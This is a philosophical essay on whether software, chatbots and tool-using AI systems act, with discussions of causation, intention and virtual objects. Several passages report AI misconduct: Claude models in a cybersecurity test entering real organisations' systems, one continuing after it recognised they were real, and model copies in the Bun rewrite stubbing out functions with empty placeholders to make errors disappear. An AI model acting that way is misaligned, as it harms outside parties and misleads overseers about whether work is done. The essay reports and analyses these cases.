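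The theory also deals fairly well with the question of where software acts. Alvarez and Hyman say that if the queen poisoned the king on Tuesday in Elsinore and he died on Thursday in Horsholm, she killed him last week in Denmark. The answer is vague because it has to cover both the poisoning and the death. They cite a 1997 letter to *The Economist* that asks whether an Indian programmer who repairs a computer in London by satellite does so in London or Bangalore. On their view, the place has to be large enough to include both.

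When an AI system deletes a file, it can be hard to say which thing acted. The language model produces a command, another program runs it, and the operating system removes the file. Alvarez and Hyman face a similar problem with people. When someone raises an arm, events in the brain make it rise. Alvarez and Hyman doubt that the person causes those events, and would rather say that parts of the person's body do. But they are unsure whether the person or parts of the body cause a muscle to contract. The line between what the whole causes and what its parts cause is even less clear in software, since developers can combine the same parts in different ways.

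The manager can also claim to have deleted the file, because she asked for the space. Hyman accepts such conclusions. We say that Louis XIV built Versailles, although he laid no bricks, and we add "personally" or "with his own hands" when we mean something narrower. Critics object that the theory implies too many doers, since several agents may help to cause a result that only one of them brings about as her own deed. *Causing Things and Doing Things* develops a distinction between causing and doing from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's work on causation in the law. Stout (2010), in *What are you causing in acting?*, attacks the more basic assumption that acting consists in causing an event of a corresponding type. The objection about too many doers matters in the example because we want to know whether the manager did something through the system or the system did something at her request.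 Saying that both caused the file to disappear doesn't settle this, since it is true in either case.

### Seeing to it that

Since the 1980s, the logician Nuel Belnap and others have developed a logic that speaks of guaranteeing a result instead of causing it. Its central expression is "the agent sees to it that", which logicians shorten to "stit". The logic pictures time as a tree. At any moment there is one past and there are many possible futures, called histories. An agent's choice rules out some of these histories but usually leaves more than one, because the rest depends on chance and on other agents. In a standard version, which John Horty and Belnap published in 1995, an agent sees to it that A is true when two conditions hold:

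1. A is true in every history that the agent's choice leaves open.
2. A is false in at least one history that was possible at that moment.

The first condition is that the choice guarantees the result, and the second is that the result was not already settled. Without the second condition, everyone would always count as seeing to it that two and two make four.

Suppose the system can either send the command to delete the invoice file or not send it. The file is gone in every remaining history if it sends the command, but survives in at least one if it doesn't. The system meets both conditions, provided both choices are really open to it. If a nightly clean-up were certain to remove the file at the same moment, the system would fail the second condition.

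The first condition is very strict. If there was any chance that the disk would fail to carry out the command, the system did not see to it that the file disappeared, even though the disk did carry it out. Likewise, an archer who hits a distant target hasn't seen to it that she hits it if a gust of wind might have carried the arrow away. The second condition is weaker than von Wright's, because it requires only that the file might have remained, not that it would have. This is an advantage when the alternative was a matter of chance. If the disk was likely to fail that night, for example, there may be no fact about whether the file would have remained.

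The logic does not explain what makes something a choice. If we assigned a radioactive atom two options, decaying and not decaying, it would "see to it" that it decays. A language model picks its next word by a weighted random draw, which also leaves several futures open, but a draw is not obviously a choice. A program that can only do one thing at each moment could never meet both conditions, and neither could a human being in a deterministic world. We can use the logic to work out precisely what follows from an agent's choice, but we must first specify which things are agents and what their options are. This suits its usual applications, which start from things already known to be agents. For example, *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types* (Bentzen, 2009) applies it to strategic situations.

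### Keeping still and guarding a door

A natural objection to the change-based account is that some actions don't change anything. A soldier on parade keeps still, and a guard keeps a door shut.

Von Wright's third and fourth types answer part of this. If people are pushing at the door, the guard is suppressing a change, because it would open without her. The soldier would sway or slump if his muscles did not keep correcting his posture. Hyman's definition is narrower. It excludes holding one's breath, because to prevent a motion is to cause it not to occur. He admits that this draws the line with "unnatural sharpness" and defends his definition as a simple model. For software, von Wright's version seems better, because a program that stops a clean-up from removing the invoices makes as much difference to the file as one that deletes them.

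But on some nights nobody comes near the door, and it would have stayed shut without the guard. She suppresses nothing on those nights, but she is surely doing something. Von Wright distinguishes acts from activities. An act brings about an event, whereas an activity, such as running or reading, keeps a process going and need not have a lasting effect. Guarding is best understood as an activity. The guard watches and listens, and would step in if someone tried the handle.

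A child playing hide-and-seek may lie still without any effort, and would have stayed in the same place if she had fallen asleep. Von Wright would say that she forbears to move, meaning that she can move but doesn't. He uses "action" to cover both acts and forbearances. The logic of "seeing to it that" has an equivalent of forbearance, since an agent refrains from doing something by seeing to it that she does not do it.

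Alvarez and Hyman deny that failing to do something is an action, because it isn't causing an event. If a cook forgets to take a sauce off the hob and it burns, they say, his forgetting is not an action. This keeps the account simple, but it means that people can intentionally fail to do something, and deserve blame for it, without performing an action.

In its weakest sense, forbearance is also too easy for software to achieve. Every program that could have deleted the invoices and did not has forborne to delete them, and one computer might hold hundreds of such programs. Von Wright describes stronger senses. In one, the agent must know that she can do the thing. In another, she must also decide not to, and in the strongest she must feel some temptation. The child in hiding forbears in at least the second of these senses. To say the same of a program, we would have to show not only that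 the invoices are still there, but also that the program knew it could delete them and decided not to.

### Acid and volcanoes

If acting is just causing a change that would not otherwise have happened, then acid acts when it dissolves metal, and a volcano acts when it buries a town.

Alvarez and Hyman accept this, and say that a volume of acid is a genuine agent, though it can't act intentionally. The philosopher Richard Taylor had argued that acid cannot be an agent, because it makes no sense to say that it is up to the acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. They reply that this shows only that the acid has no choice about using its power to dissolve zinc, not that it lacks the power. Wong's sceptic treats the claim that a volcano destroyed a village as a manner of speaking, but Hyman takes it literally. He says "grind" has the same meaning whether a cook grinds meat or a bird's gizzard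 grinds seeds. We assume that the cook knows what she is doing because of what we know about cooks, not because of what the word means.

Hyman also replies to the view that matter only passes on changes that began elsewhere. John Locke argued that when one ball strikes another, it transfers motion rather than producing it, since it loses as much as the other gains. Hyman answers that if producing motion meant adding to the total, people could not produce any either, short of a miracle. Similarly, the manager's request prompted the tool-using system, but this does not show that the system merely passed the request on, since people also bring things about when they act on requests.

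These arguments make a reasonable case that "the system deleted the file" is literally true, but they make that conclusion much less interesting. If the system acted only in the sense that acid acts, nobody has a reason to ask what it was trying to do or whether it should have done something else. Alvarez and Hyman do not claim otherwise, since they treat intentional agency as a special kind of agency that acid lacks. In *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), Hyman separates the physical dimension of human agency, which is causing change, from its psychological, ethical and intellectual dimensions.

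Some cases fall between acid and people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places goal-directed activity between involuntary behaviour and intentional action, and gives Harry Frankfurt's spider as an example. A spider walking across a table directs its own legs. If a boy pulls them with strings, the legs may move in the same way, but the spider isn't walking. Chai and Railton make a similar contrast between a robotic vacuum cleaner and a particle of dust in a draught. Both might trace the same path across a room, but only the vacuum cleaner uses outside information and its own resources to accomplish a task. If the tool-using system searches for large files, deletes one and checks whether there is now enough space, it is more like the vacuum cleaner than the dust, and so has a claim to minimal agency that acid does not.

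### Intention and description

Suppose now that the manager does the job herself. She presses a key, deletes the invoices and frees up disk space. She also unknowingly destroys the only records that would have satisfied a tax inspector.

If we ask the manager why she is pressing the key, she will say she is deleting the invoices. If we ask why she is doing that, she will say she needs the space. Each answer to Anscombe's question "Why?" gives a wider description under which she is acting intentionally. But if we ask why she is destroying the tax records, she will say she didn't know she was. So she intentionally deleted the invoices but did not intentionally destroy the tax records, although the invoices were the tax records. A description can also be too narrow for the action to be intentional under it. Anscombe's man at the pump is intentionally pumping water, but he need not be intentionally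 contracting certain muscles or tapping out the rhythm the handle makes.

Philosophers disagree about how many actions the manager performed. Anscombe and Davidson count only one. Alvarez and Hyman count actions by their results. If Fred is the Secretary of State, Mary's making Fred blush and her making the Secretary of State blush are one action, because there is only one blush. If Jessica opens a trap by pulling a lever, she performs two actions, because the lever's moving and the trap's opening are different events. By this test, deleting the invoices and destroying the tax records are the same action, but deleting the invoices and making room are not. Both sides accept that a single action can be intentional under some descriptions and not others, as when a man intentionally kills someone without knowing that the person is his father.

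Feinberg's accordion effect lets us describe the manager's act by its later consequences too. If the firm fails its tax inspection and has to close, we can say that she deleted a file, that she made the firm fail its inspection, or that she ruined the firm. In von Wright's terms, each extension turns a consequence of one act into the result of another. Extending the description doesn't change what she intended, so she did not intentionally ruin the firm.

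Davidson took this effect to be a mark of agency, since it applies to Jones but not to his bat. But we also say that acid ate through a pipe, flooded the cellar and ruined the carpets, so the effect cannot show that something is an agent in more than the sense in which acid is. We also usually stop extending the description when another agent freely steps in. If the inspector forges a document against the firm, the inspector is the one who ruins the firm. So whether we say that the manager did everything the system did at her request depends partly on whether we think the system is an agent.

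### Causing the result in the right way

An intention and a matching result are not enough for an intentional action. For the climber on the rope, the problem arises between his desire and his behaviour. It can also arise later, between the behaviour and its result. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise frightens a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man intended to kill the victim and caused his death, but not in anything like the way he intended.

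Something similar could happen with the invoices. Suppose the tool-using system writes out a plan to delete the file that contains them. The plan fills the disk, which triggers a clean-up routine that deletes the oldest file, and that happens to be the invoice file. Writing the plan led to the deletion, but even if we grant that the plan was an intention, the system didn't carry it out.

One proposed remedy requires events to roughly follow the agent's plan. This deals with the pigs and the clean-up routine, since neither was part of a plan. It works less well for the climber, who may have had no more detailed plan than to let go. Another remedy requires the agent to guide the behaviour as it happens. The climber's trembling hand would have loosened even if he had changed his mind, whereas a person who is deliberately letting go can stop.

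Engineers can test software for guidance by moving the invoices it needs to another folder and seeing whether it looks for them, or by withdrawing the request halfway through and seeing whether it stops. Guidance helps to explain what it is to carry out an intention in the right way, but whether software has intentions is a separate question, because even a thermostat adjusts its behavior in response to the temperature of the room.

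### A theory of action without intention

In *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, Striano removes will and intention from the theory of action. He defines an action as purposeful behaviour that solves "compatibility problems" and establishes a "metastable" equilibrium by transmitting information. Such an equilibrium is relatively stable but still contains tensions that can lead to further change.

Striano takes much of this from cybernetics, the study of control and self-regulation in animals and machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Its central idea is feedback, in which information about the outcome of a system's behaviour returns to the system and alters what it does next. From the social psychologist George Herbert Mead, Striano takes the idea that an act begins with a stimulus and ends with a response. The response may be immediate or come after a delay in which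 the agent selects among possible responses. Striano says that people and machines both do this and differ mainly in how they select.

The tool-using system fits the theory easily. It receives the information that the disk is too full for work to continue, selects a response, deletes the file and checks the effect. Striano would call it "reflexive" if it adjusts its behaviour to earlier successes and failures. A script that empties the same folder every midnight would be merely automatic. He regards AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, as highly reflexive.

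The theory requires purposeful behaviour, so it appears to exclude acid and volcanoes, which makes it narrower than Alvarez and Hyman's. It is still very broad. Striano says he wants to grant agency to any artificial entity, and the thermostat is one of Wiener's examples of feedback. The "inner purpose" that Striano attributes to AI systems is also rather thin, since it consists of solving problems in a finite number of steps and revising the strategy in light of the results. This describes how such a system works on any task, so we can't learn from it what the system was trying to achieve when it deleted the invoices.

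More seriously, Striano's definition loses the connection between acting and having reasons. Anscombe's question separates the manager's intentional deletion of the invoices from her unintentional destruction of the tax records, even though they are the same event. Striano's definition offers no way to make this distinction for a system. We can use it to describe the deletion as solving the problem of the full disk and creating a new one with the tax inspector, but that description would be equally true if nobody, human or artificial, had meant to do anything.

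Striano thinks that when artificial agents cause harm, their designers often lack the control and foresight that personal accountability requires, but still share a wider responsibility with the institutions that should have supervised the system. The artificial agent's own part is less clear. When an employee deletes the wrong file, we ask her what she thought she was doing, and her answer affects both what we say she did and how much we blame her. Under Striano's theory, we could ask the tool-using system the same question, but its answer would not affect whether it had acted.

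## Does producing text or code change anything in the world?

On the change-based account, a system that deletes a file has at least changed something. A chatbot is a harder case because it directly changes only the words on a screen. But those words can have further effects, and language models produce more than conversation. A person may read the output and act on it, as the traveller does when she follows the instructions for cancelling her hotel booking. A program may execute it, as the hotel's software does with the tool-using system's command. Or the output may itself be what somebody wanted, such as a translation or software. In each case we can ask what changed and who changed it.

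### When a person acts on the text

Without the chatbot's reply, the traveller might never have found the red button, so the reply was one of the causes of the cancellation. Yet it is natural to say that she cancelled the booking and that the chatbot at most told her how. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* offers a principle that explains this. If one person creates a situation and a second person freely, deliberately and knowingly exploits it, the second person's act normally breaks the causal connection between the first person's conduct and the result. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act.

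Summers explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (2018) that Hart and Honoré arrived at this principle by studying how people ordinarily talk about causes. When people explain why a house burned down, they mention a short circuit, which is abnormal, or a cigarette that somebody dropped. They don't mention the oxygen in the air, although there would have been no fire without it. Summers argues that psychological experiments support the idea that people pick out abnormal events and voluntary choices as causes. Hart and Honoré treat a voluntary choice this way even when anyone could have predicted it. So even if users nearly always follow a chatbot's instructions, that doesn't make their actions the chatbot's.

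In *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the death, because informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) objects that an addict craving his next dose is a strange model of free choice. But even the principle's defenders don't deny that choices have causes. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer who argued for it, accepted that researchers can study the influences on human behaviour like any others. The principle is about whom to credit or blame for a result, so the chatbot's reply may still have made a difference.

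Deception and pressure weaken the principle because they make a choice less informed or less free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* observes that we naturally say someone who coerces or deceives another person caused her to act, but we don't usually say this of someone who merely advised her. For example, someone might encourage a weak swimmer to go out to sea by falsely promising to rescue him. The swimmer chooses to go, but he doesn't know how dangerous it is.

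The English Court of Appeal relied on this comparison in *Field*, where the defendant had encouraged a man he wanted dead to drink large amounts of whisky. It upheld the conviction because the victim did not know what the defendant was trying to achieve. This reasoning is questionable because, as *Novus Actus and Beyond* points out, the victim knew he was drinking whisky, and a secret motive doesn't make whisky more dangerous the way a broken promise makes swimming more dangerous.

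Joel Feinberg treated this as a matter of degree. On his view, the more predictable a person's response, the less likely it is to break the connection, whether or not it was voluntary. If a slight prompt is enough to set someone off, her own character explains most of her act. If it takes a very strong prompt, the act partly belongs to whoever supplied it, especially if that person meant to produce the act. Feinberg's view and Hart and Honoré's principle give different results when a chatbot gives the same advice to a million people and nearly all of them follow it. Under Hart and Honoré's principle, each user's choice is still her own, while on Feinberg's view the predictability of the response strengthens its connection with the advice.

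Suppose the chatbot falsely tells the traveller that the hotel has closed, and she cancels her booking for that reason. Because her choice was uninformed, we have grounds to trace the cancellation back to what misled her. This does not show that the chatbot cancelled the booking, since things that are not agents can also mislead people. A misprinted timetable, for example, can make someone miss a train. Hart and Honoré's principle helps us choose between people whom we already know to be agents, so we need some other way to find out whether the chatbot is one. Feinberg's version has the same limitation, because it gives weight to what the first party intended, and we don't know that the chatbot intended anything.

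### An experiment with real money

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much a conversation can change what people do. The 2,888 participants in their online study each received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a text conversation. Of these participants, 1,528 talked with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 talked with one of 18 professional canvassers, and 341 had a control conversation on a non-political subject. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The researchers instructed the model to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

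Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. People who had talked to the model were more likely to donate, and those who donated gave more. Since the researchers assigned participants at random, the conversations very probably explain the difference. When the researchers offered another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either the model or the canvassers. The participants were paid volunteers deciding what to do with a pound they had just received, so the figures may not apply to people spending their own savings.

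Producing text clearly changed something here, since a charity received money it would not otherwise have had. The participants chose to give that money. They could have kept the pound, and nobody threatened them, but it is less clear that they were well informed. Elsewhere in the research, participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". If a donor gives because of a false figure about what her money will achieve, her choice is less informed than she thinks, whether or not anyone meant to deceive her.

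The size of the effect is not evidence that the model was trying harder than the canvassers. In a related experiment on political opinions, the AI systems wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while elite debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI system to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction limited how much information the system could deliver, but there is no reason to think it made the system care less about winning.

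### When a program executes the output

When the tool-using system sends the command to cancel the booking, the hotel's software automatically carries it out if it has the right form and permissions. No free and informed choice comes between the output and the cancellation, so nothing there interrupts the causal chain.

The results can be serious, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows. Anthropic had been testing whether its Claude models could break into a fictional organisation's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered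 real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. In the worst case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

The title of Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, attributes the hacking to the models. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits what their developers want. A company has an interest in describing its product's behaviour in a way that makes it seem easy to fix. But the models can have hacked the organizations even if the failure was operational. A soldier who shoots someone because his officers told him his live rounds were blanks has still shot that person, even though the failure was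 operational.

The soldier intentionally fires his rifle but does not intentionally wound anyone. His case is clear because we already know that soldiers have intentions and only have to work out which ones he had. We can't tell from the break-ins whether the models had any, so we can't say with the same confidence that they intentionally attacked the target in the exercise and unintentionally broke into a real company. That applies even to the one organisation of the three that was not a target, which a model harmed without knowing that it existed. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

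The records of what the models generated reveal more about their aims than the damage does. One model recognised that the systems were real and continued anyway. A second considered the possibility but returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and a third stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. Still, any attempt to determine the models' aims would have to start with differences like these, which an organisation would not see by looking only at its own damaged systems.

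### When the output is the product

When someone asks a chatbot to translate a letter, the translation comes into existence without that person doing anything further. Von Wright called this producing. The same is true of software, and *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large example in detail. Bun is a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner created it in the programming language Zig, and in May 2026 he used Claude to rewrite all 535,496 lines in Rust, which automatically prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The rewrite took 11 days, and he estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so his assessment is not independent.

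He organised the work as about 50 automated routines. Typically one copy of the model wrote some code, two others looked for faults in it, and another corrected them. At their fastest, the copies produced about 1,300 lines a minute. Within days they had written a vast amount of Rust code, but none of it worked yet. Getting a working program took longer. The copies had to work through about 16,000 errors that kept the code from compiling into a program that could run, and then through the failures in Bun's existing tests.

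When Sumner told the copies to get the code to compile, they began replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders. This removed the errors, but also the functionality. He stopped it by changing the reviewers' instructions. So an output can match the wording of a request without serving its purpose, and the output alone doesn't show whether the system misunderstood that purpose or never had any grasp of it.

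Sumner says "I rewrote Bun in Rust", but he also says that Claude wrote the code. Both can be true, just as Louis XIV and his masons both built Versailles. Sumner chose the language, spent about three hours working out the translation rules with the model, monitored the routines and decided to adopt the result. But he did not choose most of the individual lines, and nobody can read 1,300 lines a minute. If the model is not an agent, it seems that nobody wrote those lines in the sense that Sumner wrote the original ones.

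A camera can produce a detailed picture without having a purpose of its own. When a photographer takes a picture of a tree without deciding where each leaf goes, we don't conclude that the camera decided. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the tasks that language models perform as "purpose-structured" but not purposeful. The phrase fits the Bun project fairly well, because people had supplied the existing program, the tests and the translation rules that gave the work its direction. This doesn't prove that the model had no purpose of its own, but it explains how the work could have been so orderly without one.

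The text or code a system produces can also have further effects. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new version of Bun appeared to be running on millions of devices. The text had become a program that computers were running for people who had never heard of the rewrite.

### Records and virtual objects

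Changing data can change something real, although a sceptic might object that it changes only the data. The objection is partly right for some records. If someone alters yesterday's temperature in a weather log, the log changes but yesterday's weather does not. A hotel booking is different, because its record does not describe something that exists elsewhere. A traveller has a booking largely because the hotel treats its records as saying she has one, and the same is true of money in a bank account. Deleting the record does not always cancel the booking, since she may still have a right to her room if a fault wipes the database. But if the hotel acts on the changed record and gives her room to someone else, she can no longer stay in it.

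Objects in computer games are a harder test, since they seem to be make-believe. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in "The Virtual and the Real" (2017) that virtual objects are real digital objects. On his view, a virtual sword is a data structure physically present in a computer, and it has causal powers because it affects other data structures and what the players see. It is not a real sword, but a virtual calculator is a real calculator, since all that matters about a calculator is that it calculates. By this reasoning, the hotel's electronic booking is a real booking.

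Chalmers's opponents say that a sword in a video game exists only in a fiction, like a sword in a novel, and that the data structure behind it merely helps players imagine it. They can still accept that the data structure is real and that deleting it changes something. The two sides disagree about whether the data structure is the sword, and that disagreement has very little bearing on things like invoices.

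In "Bodies, Selves" (2008), J. David Velleman discusses people who act through virtual bodies, called avatars, in the online world Second Life. He contrasts this with make-believe, in which a child pretending to be a pilot can simply decide that the plane has landed. A participant in Second Life who wants her avatar on the other side of a wall has to get it there by means that the software allows, and other people may be in the way. She also has real reasons for what she does, such as wanting to meet a friend. Once she is skilled, she no longer thinks about the keys she is pressing and simply intends to walk across the room. Velleman concludes that she literally performs fictional actions.

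Chalmers would say that a participant in a virtual world performs real actions on digital objects. On both his view and Velleman's, someone can act in a virtual world, so we can't deny that software acts just because it works only on digital things. But in Velleman's argument, the participant's intentions are what make the avatar's movements actions. Suppose a simple script moves another avatar across the same room. The two movements may look identical, and they make the same changes to the data, but the argument gives us no reason to say that the script is walking. To extend the argument to a language model that controls an avatar, we would have to show that the model has something like the participant's reasons.

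### Digital and physical actions

Researchers in robotics distinguish instead between working on data and working on physical things. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines digital AI as AI that operates on text, images, software and structured records. Physical AI perceives and influences physical processes, and uses feedback to adjust what it does. A system may explain correctly how to pick up a glass and still be unable to do it, because it can't estimate the glass's weight or notice when it starts to slip.

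The team also argues that physical mistakes are harder to undo. Engineers can restart a simulation from a saved state, but they have no easy and exact way to restore a spilled chemical or a broken part. This is a good practical reason to be especially careful with robots, but it does not reliably distinguish physical actions from digital ones, because some digital changes are also permanent. A deleted file may have no backup, and nobody can make a stranger forget a leaked secret.

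The distinction also doesn't depend on having a body. By the team's definition, a system that adjusts a city's traffic lights in response to traffic is physical AI, although its sensors and signals are spread across the city. Cancelling a booking counts as digital, even though the database is stored on a physical device. A thermostat would fit the physical category better than most chatbots would, but the definition is meant to sort systems by the skills and safeguards they need, not to identify agents.

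Software can also affect the physical world through people. Bariach (2026), in *Why AI Doesn't Need A 'Mind' To Matter*, describes a website that lets AI systems hire people for errands such as hanging up signs, though he doubts how much the systems do without human direction. If a system hired someone to hang a sign, she would hang it for her own reasons, mainly the money. But she would still be carrying out the system's request, much as an employee does for a company, so her free choice would not make the system irrelevant. Hart and Honoré's principle allows for this, since it concerns a second person who is not acting in concert with the first.

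### Chatbots and tool-using systems

Bariach thinks that AI systems matter more once they can "act rather than just generate content", whether or not they have minds. He is right that a system can have serious consequences without intending them. But the donation experiment shows that generating content can have consequences too. The difference with a chatbot is that a person usually decides what happens after it responds.

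The difference between a chatbot and a tool-using system is one of degree. Many tool-using systems ask for permission before they run a command. If the user reads and understands the command, her approval is an informed choice, and the system is in much the same position as the chatbot. If she has approved two hundred commands that afternoon and no longer reads them, her choice still comes between the output and the effect, but it contributes very little. The same is true if the system describes the command wrongly. Conversely, a chatbot's user may depend on it so much that she types whatever it tells her to.

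The difference also lies outside the language model. Suppose an engineer secretly disconnects the tool-using system from the hotel's database. When the traveller asks it to cancel her booking, the model receives exactly the same text and produces the same command as it did when the connection worked, but the booking remains. The model therefore intended to cancel the booking either in both cases or in neither.

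## Can software have goals and intentions of its own?

When the traveller asks the tool-using system to cancel her booking, it sends a command to the hotel. It is natural to say that the system wanted to cancel the booking and believed the command would do it. We explain a clerk's behaviour in the same way, without looking inside her head. But we take for granted that a clerk has wants and beliefs, and we need some way to tell whether software has them.

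### The intentional stance

For Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if we need to attribute them to see real patterns in its behaviour. As Wong explains, Dennett distinguished three "stances" we can take to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we use what the thing is for, as when we expect a thermostat to turn on the heating in a cold room. From the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to it. Someone who knows that Krisztina likes Handel can predict that she will buy a ticket when the opera stages *Orlando*, without knowing anything about her brain. A Martian who could calculate everything from physics would also predict this, but would miss a real pattern in her behaviour.

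Dung applies the test to simple goals in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. We can sometimes understand a chess program better by saying that it is trying to capture the queen. Saying that a pocket calculator is trying to calculate correctly adds nothing, because the calculator doesn't keep seeking out or restoring any state. The tool-using system is more like the chess program. If the hotel's software rejects the first command because the booking number is wrong, we can predict that the system will look up the right number and try again. The chatbot passes too, since we can predict that it will explain the steps differently if the traveller can't find the red button.

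It is harder to say which goals they have. Dung thinks we can best predict a foundation model (a language model before any further training) by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. We could say a finished chatbot is trying to help the traveller, to write what a helpful assistant would write, or to write what human raters would approve of. These goals are very different, but they lead us to expect nearly the same replies, so Dennett's test gives us little reason to choose between them.

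Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach the much stronger conclusion that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They begin with ordinary observations of what ChatGPT does, and use the connections between mental states to work out what else it must have. For example, if answering a question requires knowledge and knowledge requires belief, then something that answers questions has beliefs. A sceptic will deny that ChatGPT answers questions and say that it only produces what look like answers.

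People also attribute goals readily. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers described the shapes as agents. Wong mentions this result as a warning against relying on how behaviour strikes us.

### A formal definition of intention

Researchers often avoid the problem by saying only that a system behaves as if it had a goal. *Agency from a causal perspective*, for example, interprets agency as "acting as if trying to direct the world in some particular direction". In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) try to define intention more precisely. They propose that an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to prefer its action had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's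 car. He would not start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

The formal version compares policies. A policy π is a rule that selects an output for each input, and its expected utility E_π[U] is the average score that the system would get by following it. A setting is one way in which everything left to chance might turn out. Slightly simplified, a system that follows π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if there is an alternative policy π′ such that:

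1. E_π[U] ≤ E_π′[U*], where U* is the score if certain outcomes, including this one, were guaranteed to be as they are under π, in certain settings, including this one.
2. No smaller selection of outcomes and settings would satisfy this inequality.

The second condition excludes side effects. Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with a program that recommends videos and scores 1 whenever the user watches. She watches if she gets the genre she wants, but she also watches anything addictive. To add numbers to their example, suppose she wants comedy on 40 per cent of evenings and drama on another 40 per cent. On the remaining 20 per cent she falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. The program always shows addictive videos, so its expected score is 1. It could instead always show the wrong genre.

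| What is guaranteed | Expected score for always showing the wrong genre |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 |
| She watches on comedy evenings | 0.6 |
| She watches on comedy and drama evenings | 1 |
| She watches on every evening | 1 |

If she were guaranteed to watch on comedy and drama evenings, the alternative policy would be as good as the program's own, and no smaller guarantee would be enough. So the program intends her to watch on those evenings. It does not intend her to "watch" when she is asleep, although it gets the same score for that, because its actions don't affect whether that happens.

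To apply this definition, we have to know what the system values and what it believes its outputs will do, and we usually don't know this about a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees the outcome the system is thought to intend and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that always finds the best policy when circumstances change and switches policies only for a strictly better score.

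*The Reasons that Agents Act* applies the behavioural version to a program that had learned to play a coin-collecting video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end. By this test, it had never intended to get the coin. A second program, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was, and so passed the test.

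Ward and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, it told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it answered his question about aspirin instead. This is some evidence that it intended to get him medical help. They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple". We could test the tool-using system in the same way by telling it that the hotel has already cancelled the booking. If it no longer sends the command, that would be some evidence that it intended to get the booking cancelled.

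One of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until he mentioned the explosive, or that the mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

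Another, more general problem is that we can only tell a chatbot that an outcome is guaranteed by giving it different text, so a different reply is not surprising. A thermostat also leaves the heating off if someone has already warmed the room. The proof that the two versions agree applies only to systems that choose well across a wide range of circumstances, and Ward and colleagues admit that it is unclear how far this is true of language models.

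### Behaviour and internal structure

Wong describes two ways to find out whether something is an agent. The first is to watch it, as a field biologist watches an unfamiliar animal, and ask whether it behaves like an agent. Dennett's stance and Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's, are examples of this approach. The second is to start from clear cases of agents, as a physiologist would, and ask what in their internal organisation enables them to act.

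Each approach can go wrong when used alone. The physiologist may assume that a feature of familiar agents, such as a central nervous system, is required for all agents, without showing that no other structure could serve the same purpose. The field biologist may see agents where there are none. Wong adds that if we discovered that nothing inside a system could plausibly support agency, we would stop calling it an agent, however well it behaved. Suppose the chatbot turned out to be an enormous table with a stored reply for every possible conversation. It would converse just as well, but we would no longer say that it was trying to help. Wong concludes that we have to consider behaviour and internal structure together. Grzankowski, in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, similarly criticises researchers at Microsoft for judging GPT only by its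 answers, and recommends examining what its internal activations represent.

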